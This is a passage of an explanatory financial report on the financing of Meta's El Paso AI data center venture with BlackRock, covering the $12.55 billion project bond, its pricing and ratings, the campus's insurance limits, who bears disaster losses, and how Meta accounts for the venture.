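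Moody's has the better argument about early exits, because the events most likely to make Meta leave would often lower the campus's value too. If Meta's AI products fail while its rivals prosper, another company should want the campus, and Meta could leave cheaply. But if demand for AI computing falls across the industry before the late 2030s, Meta would want to leave when buyers were scarce, and would owe the most.

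Meta has more freedom with the servers because it can put off buying them. If demand is lower than expected, Meta can leave some halls empty and save the cost of filling them, which could exceed the cost of the buildings. It would still have to pay rent on the empty halls until their leases ended.

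## The $12.5 billion bond behind BlackRock's stake

Sopaipilla Investor, not Meta or the venture, owes the entire bond, though press accounts sometimes confuse the borrower with the venture. InternetUA's *Meta залучає $12 млрд на дата-центр* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, presents BlackRock's 80% and Meta's 20% stakes in the venture as stakes in the borrower.

Proximo classifies the notes as a 144A project bond. Rule 144A lets a company sell securities to large institutions, such as insurers and pension funds, without registering them with US regulators. The seller does not have to publish its offering document, and shortly before the sale BTW Media found no public offering memorandum or term sheet. Most of what outsiders know about the terms therefore comes from rating agencies and reporters who spoke to investors.

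### What secures the notes

The notes are senior and secured, according to The DESK, so their holders come first among Sopaipilla Investor's lenders and can claim collateral if it defaults. The collateral is most likely the 80% stake and Sopaipilla Investor's bank accounts, as is usual when a holding company borrows. Bondholders have no direct claim on the campus, whose land and buildings belong to the venture, and S&P noted "the absence of a direct asset pledge".

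If Sopaipilla Investor missed a payment, its bondholders could take over the stake and become Meta's partners in the venture. They would then collect 80% of whatever the venture paid out, but they could not seize the buildings and sell them. The venture's own creditors, such as unpaid contractors, would also be paid before them, because the venture has to pay its bills before it distributes money to its owners. Lenders in this position usually insist on strict limits on the underlying company's borrowing.

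### From Meta's rent to the bondholders

If the leases are triple-net, the venture can pass on nearly all of Meta's rent, with 80% going to Sopaipilla Investor and 20% back to Meta. BlackRock's funds keep whatever is left after Sopaipilla Investor pays the bondholders.

The notes yield more than the 7% in the earlier examples, so the installments are larger. Repaying $12.55 billion at 7.534% in equal yearly payments over the 20 years from late 2028 would take about $1.23 billion a year. The venture would have to distribute $1.54 billion a year for an 80% share to cover those payments.

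If the annual rent is $1.7 billion, the top of the range that Hyperion's terms suggest, Sopaipilla Investor would receive $1.36 billion, pay bondholders $1.23 billion and have about $125 million left for BlackRock's funds. At $1.5 billion, the bottom of the range, it would fall about $35 million short every year. BlackRock is unlikely to have agreed to that, so the rent is probably near or above the top of the range, unless the notes repay principal more slowly than this example assumes.

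### The price of the notes

Sopaipilla Investor sold the notes on Monday 27 July 2026 at a yield of 7.534%, according to *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields*, a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives. The report gives the exact size as $12.55 billion, which Meta rounded to $12.5 billion and Milbank to $12.6 billion. Proximo reported that the sale was about $273 million larger than planned. Interest at the issue yield comes to about $945 million a year until Sopaipilla Investor starts repaying principal.

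The notes paid a spread of 2.875 points over Treasuries, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.66%. The benchmark was the 10-year Treasury, according to 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site. The notes mature in November 2048, but they amortize, which may explain the shorter benchmark. With equal installments from late 2028, the average dollar of principal would come back after about 15 years instead of 22.

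Sopaipilla Investor's notes sold at the same spread the banks had suggested when they began marketing them, about 2.875 points, Gambale and Barbuscia reported. Banks usually start with a higher spread and cut it as orders arrive. When Meta sold its own 30-year notes in November, for instance, the spread ended 0.3 points below the first guidance, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

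### The ratings

S&P's A+ and Fitch's AA- ratings were both preliminary when reported. According to InternetUA, KBRA also rated the bond AA-. Agencies normally base preliminary ratings on draft contracts before a sale, then assign final ratings after reviewing the signed ones. An A+ is five steps above the lowest investment-grade rating.

S&P rates Meta itself AA-, one notch above the bond, and attributed the difference to the lack of an asset pledge. Without a pledge, bondholders' efforts to claim the campus would be slower and less certain to succeed if the payments stopped, though S&P evidently considered this a small weakness compared with the strength of Meta's commitments.

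Those commitments begin before Meta pays any rent. According to InternetUA, Meta has agreed to cover construction costs above 105% of the budget. If the campus ran 10% over its $14 billion budget, or $1.4 billion, the owners would presumably split the first $700 million, with BlackRock's side paying $560 million and Meta $140 million. Meta would pay the other $700 million alone. Its total would be $840 million, three times what it would pay if the whole overrun were split 80/20.

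Meta has committed to only the first four years of the lease. Prior (2026), in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs*, another account of the Financial Times report, overstates this by writing that a 20-year lease commitment by Meta backs the notes.

Lenders have less protection against a disaster during construction. InternetUA reports that Meta must pay a large penalty if it leaves early, unless a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months. Over 18 months with no rent, Sopaipilla Investor would owe about $1.4 billion in interest, so the lenders would have to rely on insurance.

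### Why the bond is larger than BlackRock's share of the costs

BlackRock's 80% share of a $14 billion campus is $11.2 billion, or $1.35 billion less than Sopaipilla Investor borrowed. Sopaipilla Investor also expected $1.3 billion of equity from its owners and $300 million of interest income, The DESK reported. That brings its funds to $14.15 billion, of which the uses can be estimated:

| Where the money comes from | $ billions | Where it probably goes | $ billions |
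|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12.55 | 80% of development costs | 11.2 |
| Equity from BlackRock's funds | 1.3 | Interest until November 2028 | 2.2 |
| Interest earned on unspent cash | 0.3 | Fees, reserves and delays | 0.75 |
| Total | 14.15 | Total | 14.15 |

Interest during construction is enough to explain the extra borrowing. Bondholders expect interest from the day they lend the money, about 28 months before the first capacity is likely to produce rent. The money left after Sopaipilla Investor pays its share of the building costs could cover interest until about September 2029. That would leave a cushion of about ten months, which would be sensible because some buildings may start producing rent later than others.

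The $14 billion almost certainly includes the work Meta had done before the closing. If it counted only later spending, BlackRock's side would need about $13 billion for its purchase and its share of construction, leaving $1.1 billion for interest. That money would run out around September 2027, well before the campus opens.

The $300 million of interest income comes from Sopaipilla Investor borrowing everything at once. After the $4.9 billion payment at closing, it would have about $7.7 billion left to spend over the next two years. If that balance fell steadily to zero and earned 4%, it would bring in about $350 million, close to the reported figure. But Sopaipilla Investor pays over 7.5% on the same money. A construction loan drawn in stages would have avoided some of this cost, but with the risk that interest rates would rise or banks would become less willing to lend.

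Debt makes up about 90% of Sopaipilla Investor's capital ($12.55 billion of $13.85 billion). BlackRock's funds put in about $1.3 billion of their investors' money to control four-fifths of a $14 billion campus. Meta, the minority owner, contributes more than twice that amount, $2.8 billion in land, construction work and cash.

Because the layer of equity is so thin, the lenders are relying much more on Meta's promises than on the resale value of the property. When the campus is finished, Sopaipilla Investor will owe $12.55 billion against a stake that accounts for $11.2 billion of the construction cost. The whole campus would have to be worth about $15.7 billion for an 80% share to match the debt. It might be worth that much with a paying tenant, but probably not if it were empty.

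### Weak orders and a quick rally

Orders reached $20 billion on Friday 24 July, or 1.6 times the notes on offer, according to Advisor Perspectives. The average for bond sales in 2026 was closer to four times. These ratios exaggerate the difference in real demand, because investors tend to order more when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. Still, the banks had little room to lower the yield. If orders had stayed at that level, the average buyer would have received more than 60 cents' worth of notes for each dollar ordered.

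The notes nevertheless rose in price as soon as investors could trade them. In early trading on the Monday, traders quoted them at a yield about 2.6 percentage points above Treasuries, down from 2.875. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, and on the repayment schedule assumed here, a drop of that size raises the price by a little over 2%, or nearly $300 million on the whole issue. By contrast, SpaceX's first investment-grade bond had fallen after its sale in June.

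The rally suggests that Sopaipilla Investor paid somewhat more interest than it needed to. At a spread of 2.6 points, its interest bill would have been about $35 million a year lower at first. But the banks did not know on Friday that the notes would rise on Monday, and the notes probably rose because of the high yield. Early quotes are also weak evidence of lasting demand because some buyers sell within days for a quick profit.

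### What Meta paid on its own bonds

Meta sold bonds in its own name both before and after the El Paso sale. In a filing, Meta (2026) reported completing an offering on 4 May that included notes due in 2046 at 6.200% and in 2056 at 6.300%. It sold another $15 billion in November. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) gives interest rates of 5.85% on notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on notes due in 2033. The longest notes, due in 2056, paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries, nearly 0.9 points more than in the spring, according to 金融界. DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), a machine-written brief, gives the highest rate as 7.5%. That seems right, because subtracting the 2.2-point spread leaves a plausible 30-year Treasury yield of 5.3%.

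| Borrower and month of pricing | Final maturity | Yield or interest rate | Spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | 2046 | 6.200% | Not reported |
| Meta, April 2026 | 2056 | 6.300% | About 1.3 |
| Sopaipilla Investor, July 2026 | 2048, amortizing | 7.534% | 2.875 |
| Meta, November 2026 | 2033 | 6.25% | Not reported |
| Meta, November 2026 | 2056 | About 7.5% | 2.2 |

Meta paid about the same rate in November as Sopaipilla Investor had in July, but Meta was borrowing for 30 years, and investors want a higher yield on longer loans. Rates on Meta's first euro bonds, sold the same week, rise from 4.3% for notes due in 2031 to 6.05% for 2044, but only to 6.4% for 2065, according to *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026). If dollar rates follow a similar curve, a 15-year Meta bond would have paid about 7% in November, half a percentage point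 less than the El Paso notes.

The gap also depends on the date, because investors were charging Meta much more in November than in April. The El Paso spread was 1.6 points above the April spread on Meta's 30-year notes and 0.7 points above the November spread. Meta's July spread was probably in between, so the true gap then was most likely about one point. The spreads are not strictly comparable, because the El Paso notes use a 10-year Treasury as their benchmark and Meta's longest notes presumably use a 30-year one.

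With a one-point gap on $12.55 billion, the partners at first pay about $125 million a year more in interest by borrowing through Sopaipilla Investor than if Meta borrowed directly. The difference shrinks as the principal falls.

### Why highly rated debt paid a junk-bond yield

A yield of 7.534% is more common on junk bonds. The bond's long maturity explains part of the resemblance. By November, Meta was paying about as much on its own 30-year debt, despite an investment-grade rating of Aa3 from Moody's. July's fairly high Treasury yields do not explain the resemblance, because junk borrowers pay a spread on top of the same Treasuries.

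The risk of default can explain only a small part of the spread, so most of it must compensate lenders for other things. If lenders expected to recover half their money in a default and the spread only covered expected losses, a spread of 2.875 points would imply a 5.75% chance of default every year, or about 70% over 20 years. Nobody who believed that would have bought the notes, and none of the rating agencies judged the risk to be anywhere near that high.

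One reason the notes may have needed a higher yield is the amount of technology debt that investors already held. Prior reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing of all kinds to reach about $570 billion in 2026, and less than half of that had come to market by the end of May. Many funds limit how much they hold from one company or industry. A fund near its limit on Meta may be unable to buy the El Paso notes even if it considers them safe, so the borrower has to attract other buyers with a higher yield.

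Comparing the El Paso notes with the Louisiana notes gives an estimate of this effect, because the Louisiana notes finance a similar venture with the same tenant and have the same A+ rating from S&P Global Ratings. When the El Paso notes came to market, they yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than the Louisiana notes due in 2049, according to Advisor Perspectives. The rally then lowered the El Paso yield by nearly 0.3 points. If the Louisiana notes barely moved that morning, most of the gap came from selling $12.55 billion of debt in a bad week, and investors saw little extra risk in El Paso itself.

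But oversupply does not explain why both projects' notes yield so much more than Meta's own. Investors ordered $96 billion of Meta's bonds in April, nearly four times the amount on sale, although Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) described signs of fatigue. In November they ordered $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount on sale. Meta had to offer higher yields to get those orders, but its spreads were still lower than those Sopaipilla Investor had paid.

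The structure of the project notes probably accounts for most of that remaining difference. Their holders depend on an unfinished campus, a four-year lease and a guarantee with conditions. The notes are also harder to resell, because only large institutions can buy 144A notes, and they repay principal in installments, which is a drawback for an investor who wants to lock in a yield until 2048. A buyer could reasonably accept the A+ rating and still ask for an extra percentage point of yield.

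The effect of doubts about AI spending is harder to isolate, because the same news increases both the doubts and the expected supply of bonds. Alphabet raised its capital spending forecast in the week of the sale, and Gambale and Barbuscia reported renewed concern over whether such investments would pay off. Oil prices were also surging for an unrelated reason, the war in Iran.

Some evidence suggests that investors were worried about Meta in particular. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, links the higher price Meta paid in November to a deeper worry about how companies will fund AI. A general glut of technology bonds should have hurt Alphabet too. Reuters reported that Meta had also expanded plans for a share sale that could raise $97.5 billion, days before its dollar bond sale that month. New equity makes Meta's lenders safer, but a company that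 seeks that much expects to spend far more than it earns.

The 2.875 points can be roughly broken down into four parts. Meta paid 1.3 on its own long bonds in April, and about 0.3 was a discount that disappeared on the first morning. If half of the later rise in Meta's spread had happened by July, general worries about technology debt added a little under 0.5. That leaves about 0.8 points for the structure, more than for either the discount or the debt worries. This split depends heavily on the assumption about Meta's spread, and a larger rise by July would leave less for the structure.

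It is also unclear who pays for the high yield. Prior describes it as Meta's cost, which is correct if Meta and BlackRock set the rent after the bond was priced, or agreed on a formula that adjusts the rent to that price. If they fixed the rent beforehand, the extra interest reduces the return to BlackRock's funds instead. The 0.4 percentage points over the Louisiana notes would then cost the funds about $50 million a year at first, a large part of the $125 million they would keep in the example with $1.7 billion of rent.

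## Insurance and the role of Marsh

Marsh, a global insurance broker, worked for both sides of the El Paso deal. A broker helps a client decide how much insurance to buy, then finds insurers willing to sell it. Mixides (2026) reported in *Marsh provides risk and insurance services for Meta’s Texas AI data centre* that Marsh gave Meta project risk analysis and insurance services. Recamara (2026) reported in *$14 billion El Paso data center puts Marsh on both sides* that Marsh was also a technical adviser to BlackRock's funds, alongside Turner & Townsend and the consultancy Charles River Associates.

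Marsh's two clients, Meta and the funds, may want different things from an insurance policy. If the leases are triple-net, Meta pays the premiums and has a reason to keep them low, unless it must also pay for uninsured damage. The funds and their lenders would benefit from higher coverage limits without paying directly for them. If Marsh advised the funds on insurance, it was reviewing arrangements it had helped Meta make.

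In *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center*, the Chinese financial news service Zhitong Finance cited an unnamed legal adviser who warned of a possible conflict of interest when a broker designs the risk structure for several parties and also sells them insurance. It reported no reply from Marsh. Mixides quoted Mike Mathews, who leads Marsh's digital infrastructure practice, on helping clients manage interconnected risks, but not on the firm's two roles.

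El Paso's insurance limits are unusually low, so one concern is that Marsh wanted to please Meta, which will need insurance for many more campuses. This is more plausible here than the usual worry that brokers sell too much insurance because commissions tend to rise with premiums. BlackRock's funds presumably knew about Marsh's work for Meta, and they had other advisers. The bondholders did not choose Marsh and have more reason to be concerned.

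### What the insurance covers

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the campus was not insured against a total loss. Zhitong Finance, citing people familiar with the matter, gave these limits, meaning the most that insurers will pay:

| Policy | Limit | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage during construction | $427 million | About $5 million |
| Property damage in operation | $450 million, rising 2% a year | Not reported |
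| Rent lost to construction delays | $218 million | Not reported |
| Terrorism | $645 million | Not reported |
| Liability to other people and companies | $50 million | About $1 million |

The operating limit is 3.2% of the $14 billion development cost, and the construction limit is just over 3%. After 20 annual increases of 2%, the operating limit would be about $670 million, still less than 5% of the original cost.

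These figures come from a single account. 金融界's *Meta(META.US)与贝莱德(BLK.US)140亿美元数据中心陷“保险黑洞* (2026), dated 17 August, is the same article in Chinese, so it does not confirm them independently. The article also wrongly places El Paso on ERCOT, the isolated grid that serves most of Texas, when the city is on the western US grid. It makes another mistake in adding the bond to BlackRock's $4.9 billion in cash, because the bond helped fund that cash. Still, the insurance figures probably come from a real list of policies, because the terrorism limit is exactly the sum of the construction and delay limits, as if the buyer wanted as much protection against an attack as against a fire.

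The delay policy is small, at $218 million. That would replace less than two months of the estimated rent or cover nearly three months of interest on the bond. Together with the estimated ten-month cushion in Sopaipilla Investor's budget, it could cover interest payments through a delay of about a year.

Meta's servers probably need separate insurance. Most construction policies cover only the building and its basic systems, and owners insure computing hardware under other programs, according to ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*. Some halls in El Paso will also be running while crews build others next to them. Caroline St. Clair of Aon, another large broker, told ENR that a construction accident could then damage a working hall and lead to a complicated claim on several policies.

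### Why insurers do not cover the full cost

Insurers used to cover large construction projects for their full replacement cost, but data centers became too large for that. Cantrell, a construction lawyer, cites figures from the insurer Zurich, whose average insured data center project grew from about $150 million to roughly $3 billion in five years. Insurers now base their limits on the *probable maximum loss*, an engineering estimate of the largest loss likely from a single event such as a fire or storm.

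Suppose a campus has 14 buildings worth $1 billion each, far enough apart that fire cannot spread between them. Engineers expect sprinklers and fire walls to confine even a bad fire to 40% of one building. That would cause $400 million of damage, plus perhaps $50 million for clearing debris and cleaning up smoke. The probable maximum loss is therefore $450 million, on a campus worth $14 billion. Fire could destroy the whole campus only if it broke out separately in all 14 buildings, so the owner would gain little by paying the extra premium for a $14 billion policy.

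The El Paso campus is similarly spread out, over 1,039 acres. If it has about 14 buildings when finished, including the 12 planned beyond the first phase, its $14 billion cost averages $1 billion per building. Some buildings may be small, and the $14 billion also pays for power equipment. By this rough estimate, the reported limits would cover less than half the cost of a typical building. They are high enough only if fire protection works as designed and no single event badly damages two buildings.

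Storms are harder to contain than fires. Sedat Kunt, who leads Marsh's US construction insurance practice, told ENR that most very large US campuses are in areas exposed to tornadoes and need a separate tornado estimate. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that natural disasters could cause close to $10 billion of losses at a single data center site. El Paso is in a desert where tornadoes are rare, so the worst storm there should do much less damage than that.

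Insurers charge about $5 million a year for a $427 million construction limit, or 1.2% of the limit. The premium also has to cover smaller claims, expenses and profit, so they presumably think the chance of paying the full limit in any year is well below 1.2%.

### Could the project have bought more?

El Paso's coverage is low even for a very large data center. Kunt said he would start with a $2.5 billion limit for a $10 billion project and then refine the figure with risk models. At the same ratio, El Paso's limit would be $3.5 billion, about eight times what it reportedly has. Marsh's limits for the largest data centers usually fall between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion. Patricia Kwan, an S&P analyst, told ENR that insurance covers a third of a very large campus's value, "maybe at best half". Hyperion has about $4 billion of cover on a $30 billion campus, or 13%, according to a Clifford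 Chance lawyer quoted by EnterpriseAM.

Zhitong Finance blames the low limits on a shortage of insurance capacity, the total amount that insurers are willing to cover. Capacity is short for anyone who wants to insure a whole campus. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* predicts that the gap between insured and total value will persist as single sites reach $20 billion to $30 billion. *Data centers' insurance needs 'may be difficult to meet,' report says* (Frank, 2026) covers a report in which the insurance rating agency AM Best warned that data centers will need an amount of coverage unprecedented in the property insurance market.

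But a shortage does not explain a limit as low as $427 million. Marsh's Nimbus program, launched in June 2025, offers up to $2.7 billion for a construction project, including cover for delays. Aon raised its program's limit to $3.5 billion in April 2026. In August, Marsh launched Stratus, a program for campuses already in operation, according to *Marsh launches $10 billion property exchange for data center risk* (Recamara, 2026). Stratus gives access to up to $10 billion of cover from 30 insurers and investors, though each decides which risks to accept. Stratus came too late for the July financing, but the venture could still use it before the campus opens in 2028.

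Delay cover is harder to find. Kunt said that the rent lost to a delay on a very large campus can come close to the cost of building it, and that insurers offer less capacity when a buyer wants that loss covered. Without delay cover, Marsh could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion of property insurance. The difficulty of finding delay cover might explain El Paso's small delay policy, but not its low property limits.

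Price does not seem to have been the obstacle either. At the construction policy's 1.2% rate, a $3.5 billion limit would cost about $41 million a year, compared with about $945 million a year in interest on the bond. The cost might be lower, because insurers normally charge less for cover that pays only after a very large loss. Meta and BlackRock therefore probably judged a bigger loss too unlikely to be worth insuring, or Meta agreed to absorb part of it. Large technology companies often insure themselves through *captives*, insurance companies they own. Meta may also have other cover that press accounts do not list. For Hyperion, it assembled several "towers", or stacks of policies from different insurers, according to Insurance Insider US's *Meta piecing together major limit for mega data center*.

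The broker Willis would not object to a low limit if good modeling supported it. *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says* (Rosanes, 2026) reports Willis's argument that many data centers have too much insurance because their owners seek the most the market can provide, which Willis puts at $15 billion, without working out how much they need. Willis has an interest in selling risk analysis, but its warning also goes against its interest in selling large policies, which earn brokers money.

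Willis's argument applies better to Meta than to the lenders. Meta has 29 data centers and large cash reserves, so it can absorb an unlikely loss at one of them. Sopaipilla Investor has no other resources, so the same loss might leave it unable to pay its debt.

### Lenders and the uninsured remainder

According to Swiss Re, lenders have been pressing for insurance limits that cover full construction costs, but the market cannot provide them at a reasonable price. In *Viewpoint*, S&P analyst Delpuech (2026) wrote that the gap "might become a capital-structure constraint", meaning it could limit how much a project can borrow. Delpuech expects that lenders may come to favor property that owners can credibly restore after a disaster. Lenders also have trouble passing on the risk. Insurers that protect them against a borrower's default are starting to reach their own limits, Marsh's Alex Wolfson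 said in Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*.

By September, *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) was calling skeptical insurers the latest headache for developers. But clear cases of lenders refusing to finance a campus because of its insurance are hard to find. EnterpriseAM reports that backers of sought-after projects have to accept some risk if they want to take part.

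Zhitong Finance links the weak orders for the El Paso bond to the project's risks. Insurance may have contributed, but the notes rose in price on the first morning, which suggests that it was not a major worry. Large investors would normally have seen the insurance terms before buying.

### Who would pay for a disaster

Suppose an explosion destroys $3 billion of buildings soon after the campus opens, and insurers pay $450 million, leaving $2.55 billion. Under a strict triple-net lease, Meta, as the tenant, would have to repair the damage and keep paying rent in the meantime. It would bear the whole $2.55 billion, and bondholders would lose nothing. Other leases suspend the rent until the building is usable again and leave some or all of the repairs to the landlord. Meta did not say in July which kind it had signed.

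Some evidence suggests that Meta's duty is limited. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin said that Meta must cover any gap of up to $450 million after insurance pays, according to Zhitong Finance. This could mean that Meta adds up to $450 million to whatever insurers pay. But the figure matches the operating limit, so it more likely means that Meta makes up the difference if insurers pay less than $450 million. Lenders would gain little from either promise if Meta already had to repair everything.

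The possible divisions of the $2.55 billion, in billions of dollars, are:

| What the contracts require | Meta | BlackRock's side |
|---|---|---|
| Meta repairs everything | 2.55 | 0 |
| Meta adds $450 million and the owners split the rest 80/20 | 0.87 | 1.68 |
| The owners split everything 80/20 | 0.51 | 2.04 |

In both cases where the owners share the cost, BlackRock's side would owe more than the $1.3 billion of equity the funds put in. Unless the funds had promised more, they could refuse to pay and give up their stake. The bondholders would then own 80% of a damaged campus and would have to pay for repairs or accept a loss.

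Zhitong Finance presents Meta's residual value guarantee as a replacement for insurance. If the guarantee covers destroyed buildings, Meta itself is in effect insuring most of the campus. But Meta's announcement does not make clear whether the guarantee covers physical destruction. If payment depends on Meta leaving, the guarantee might pay nothing while Meta stays and argues over repairs.

The guarantee probably would not help before the campus opens, and Meta could leave without penalty if a disaster delayed the project by more than 18 months. Clifford Chance advises landlords to let tenants leave after a prolonged disaster only from the affected phase, if at all. A penalty-free exit also goes against the firm's advice to attach a fee to any termination right.

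This exit right could cost bondholders much more than the disaster itself. Suppose the $3 billion explosion happens in early 2028 and delays the campus by two years, while demand for AI computing falls. Meta leaves, and the venture sells the damaged site for $5 billion and collects $427 million from insurers. An 80% share of that money is $4.3 billion, so bondholders lose about $8.2 billion of the $12.55 billion they lent, mostly because the venture lost its tenant. If each building has its own lease and Meta can leave only the damaged ones, the loss would be far smaller.

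An 18-month delay to the whole campus would require a far worse event than the one the insurance limits appear to be based on. S&P gave the notes a rating close to Meta's own, which suggests that it considered such an event very unlikely.

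## How the venture appears in Meta's accounts

The El Paso site probably appeared in Meta's accounts four months before the companies announced the venture. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta disclosed that it had approved a plan in March to dispose of data center assets with a book value of $1.48 billion, mostly land and unfinished construction. It reclassified them as *held for sale*, a category for assets that a company expects to dispose of within a year. Meta planned to contribute them to a third party "for the purpose of co-developing data centers".

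Meta did not name the site, but El Paso fits the description. The land and construction that Meta later put into the venture were worth about $2.3 billion, and four more months of building could explain much of the $800 million increase. If the site was El Paso, Meta had decided by March to bring in a partner, before the spring reports of a mostly debt-funded project.

The whole site was still Meta's property on 30 June, the end of the second quarter, because the venture did not yet exist. The deal probably closed before the third quarter ended on 30 September. If it did, and Meta treats El Paso as it treats Hyperion, its Louisiana venture, Meta's balance sheet for that date no longer counts the campus as property and instead shows the value of Meta's 20% stake, an approach called the *equity method*. The El Paso stake would start at about $1.3 billion and grow to about $2.8 billion as Meta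 pays its share of construction. Meta's stake in the Louisiana venture stood at $2.37 billion on 31 March 2026, and that campus is expected to cost $27 billion.

Meta almost certainly accounts for the two ventures the same way, because their terms are so similar. Stanciuc reported that the structure keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. Whether it does depends on who controls the venture, how many years of rent Meta counts, and how likely Meta is to pay under its guarantee.

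### Does Meta control the venture?

A company has to *consolidate* any business it controls, which means adding all of that business's assets and debts to its own. Control usually comes from owning most of the votes. But the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had hidden large debts in entities it did not formally control. US rule makers responded with separate rules for variable interest entities, which typically have too little equity to finance themselves without other support, such as a guarantee from a sponsor.

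Under the present rules, a company consolidates such an entity if it is the *primary beneficiary*. It must meet two conditions:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It is exposed to losses or gains that could be significant to the entity.

Meta's guarantee and its 20% stake almost certainly satisfy the second condition in El Paso, so whether Meta consolidates the venture depends on whether it has power over the venture's most important activity. For the Louisiana venture, Meta said in its first-quarter report that this activity was "remarketing" the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does not have the power to direct those decisions, so it concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary and did not consolidate the venture.

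Meta would have had a harder time avoiding consolidation under the rules that applied until 2010. The test then depended mainly on who would absorb most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. In the earlier example where Meta leaves in 2032 and the El Paso campus is worth only $5 billion, Meta bears about $7.1 billion of the $9 billion loss. An accountant would have had to weigh that outcome against many milder ones, but Meta's share of the losses would have been a serious argument for consolidation.

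If Meta consolidated the venture, it would record the finished campus at about $14 billion and show $11.2 billion of the venture's equity as belonging to outside owners. It would have to record the $12.55 billion bond only if it were also the primary beneficiary of Sopaipilla Investor, which is harder to argue. Consolidation would also remove a liability from Meta's accounts, because a company cannot owe rent to a business it treats as part of itself. For anyone worried about hidden debt, the treatment of the leases and the guarantee matters more than consolidation.

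### Four years of rent or 20?

Since 2019, large US companies have had to record nearly all leases longer than a year on their balance sheets. The tenant adds up the rent for the lease term and discounts it, since a dollar due in several years is worth less than a dollar today. It records the result as a liability, along with an asset of roughly the same size for the right to use the property. The lease term covers the years the tenant cannot avoid, plus any extension it is "reasonably certain" to use.

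None of this happens until the landlord makes the property available, which in El Paso will be 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the rent belongs in the notes to the accounts, where companies disclose leases that have not started. Meta had $182.88 billion of these leases on 31 March 2026, covering data centers, rented space in shared facilities and network infrastructure, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026).

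Meta has committed to pay $12.31 billion in rent for the initial four-year lease terms in Louisiana, or about $3.1 billion a year. That annual rent is 11.4% of the Louisiana project's development cost. At the same percentage, Meta would pay about $1.6 billion a year in El Paso, or $6.4 billion over the first four years. The actual rent may be more because the El Paso bond pays a higher interest rate.

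金融界 describes Meta as taking on lease obligations of up to 20 years. The difference between 20 years and the four that Meta has actually promised is very large in accounting terms. Suppose a tenant rents a data center for $1 billion a year, an invented figure, and pays at the end of each year. At a 6% discount rate, the first payment counts as $943 million, the second as $890 million, and so on. Four payments come to $3.47 billion, while 20 come to $11.47 billion. The table follows the liability, in billions of dollars, for a tenant that stays the full 20 years and signs each extension just as the previous term ends:

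| Date | Accountants count four years at a time | Accountants count all 20 years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Lease begins | 3.47 | 11.47 |
| End of year 2 | 1.83 | 10.83 |
| End of year 4, after renewal | 3.47 | 10.11 |
| End of year 12, after renewal | 3.47 | 6.21 |
| End of year 16, after renewal | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| End of year 20 | 0 | 0 |

The tenant pays $20 billion either way, but with four-year terms its recorded liability never exceeds $3.47 billion, and investors see each new commitment only when the tenant makes it.

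At the estimated El Paso rent of $1.6 billion a year, the opening liability would be about $5.5 billion for four years and $18.4 billion for 20. The difference of almost $13 billion is about the size of the bond. But even the four-year liability, together with Meta's $2.8 billion stake, would put about $8.3 billion on Meta's balance sheet if all the leases began at once. Stanciuc's description therefore fits the construction years better than the period just after the campus opens.

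For a renewal to be "reasonably certain," accountants look for strong economic reasons to stay, such as the cost of moving or expensive improvements that the tenant would leave behind. The tenant's expectation that it will stay is not enough. Meta's most obvious reason would be the cost of moving its servers. If AI chips last three to five years, many of the first ones will be due for replacement around 2032, which would make it easier to leave. But Meta will probably fill the halls in stages, and equipment installed in 2031 would be expensive to move.

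Meta must reassess the lease term if it takes a major step of its own, such as an expensive refit that would lose its value if Meta left. The four-year liability could therefore become an eight-year one before Meta formally renews. A change in market rents alone does not require a reassessment.

### When the guarantee becomes a liability

Meta has recorded nothing for its Louisiana guarantee, which has a threshold of about $28 billion, because payments "are not probable", according to its first-quarter report. A tenant adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably owe under a guarantee. In US accounting, "probable" means likely to occur, which accountants usually take to mean well above a 50% chance.

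Several conditions have to hold before Meta owes anything, and each might be fairly likely without the combination being probable.

The rule makes the recorded amount a poor estimate of the expected cost. Suppose Meta thought there was a 30% chance that it would leave El Paso in 2032 and owe $6.6 billion, as in the earlier example, and a 70% chance that it would owe nothing. The expected cost would be about $2 billion before discounting, but Meta would record zero. If the chance of payment then rose to 80%, Meta would have to record roughly the whole $6.6 billion, again before discounting, and investors who relied on the balance sheet would have had almost no warning.

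The same guarantee counts in full when accountants decide whether a lease is closer to a rental or to a purchase. They add the entire guaranteed value to the rent, discount both, and compare the total with the value of the property. By the earlier estimate, the El Paso threshold would be about $11.6 billion after four years, which is worth $9.2 billion at the start. Adding $5.5 billion of rent gives $14.7 billion, more than the campus cost. On these numbers the El Paso leases would be *finance leases*, which analysts commonly treat as debt, rather than ordinary operating leases. The classification affects the label and the timing of expenses, but the liability would still start at about $5.5 billion.

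### The case against Meta's treatment

Critics of off-balance-sheet treatment can point to how much control and risk Meta keeps. It designed the buildings, manages their construction, and will run and occupy the whole campus. If it leaves early and the market is weak, it also pays for most of the fall in the property's value.

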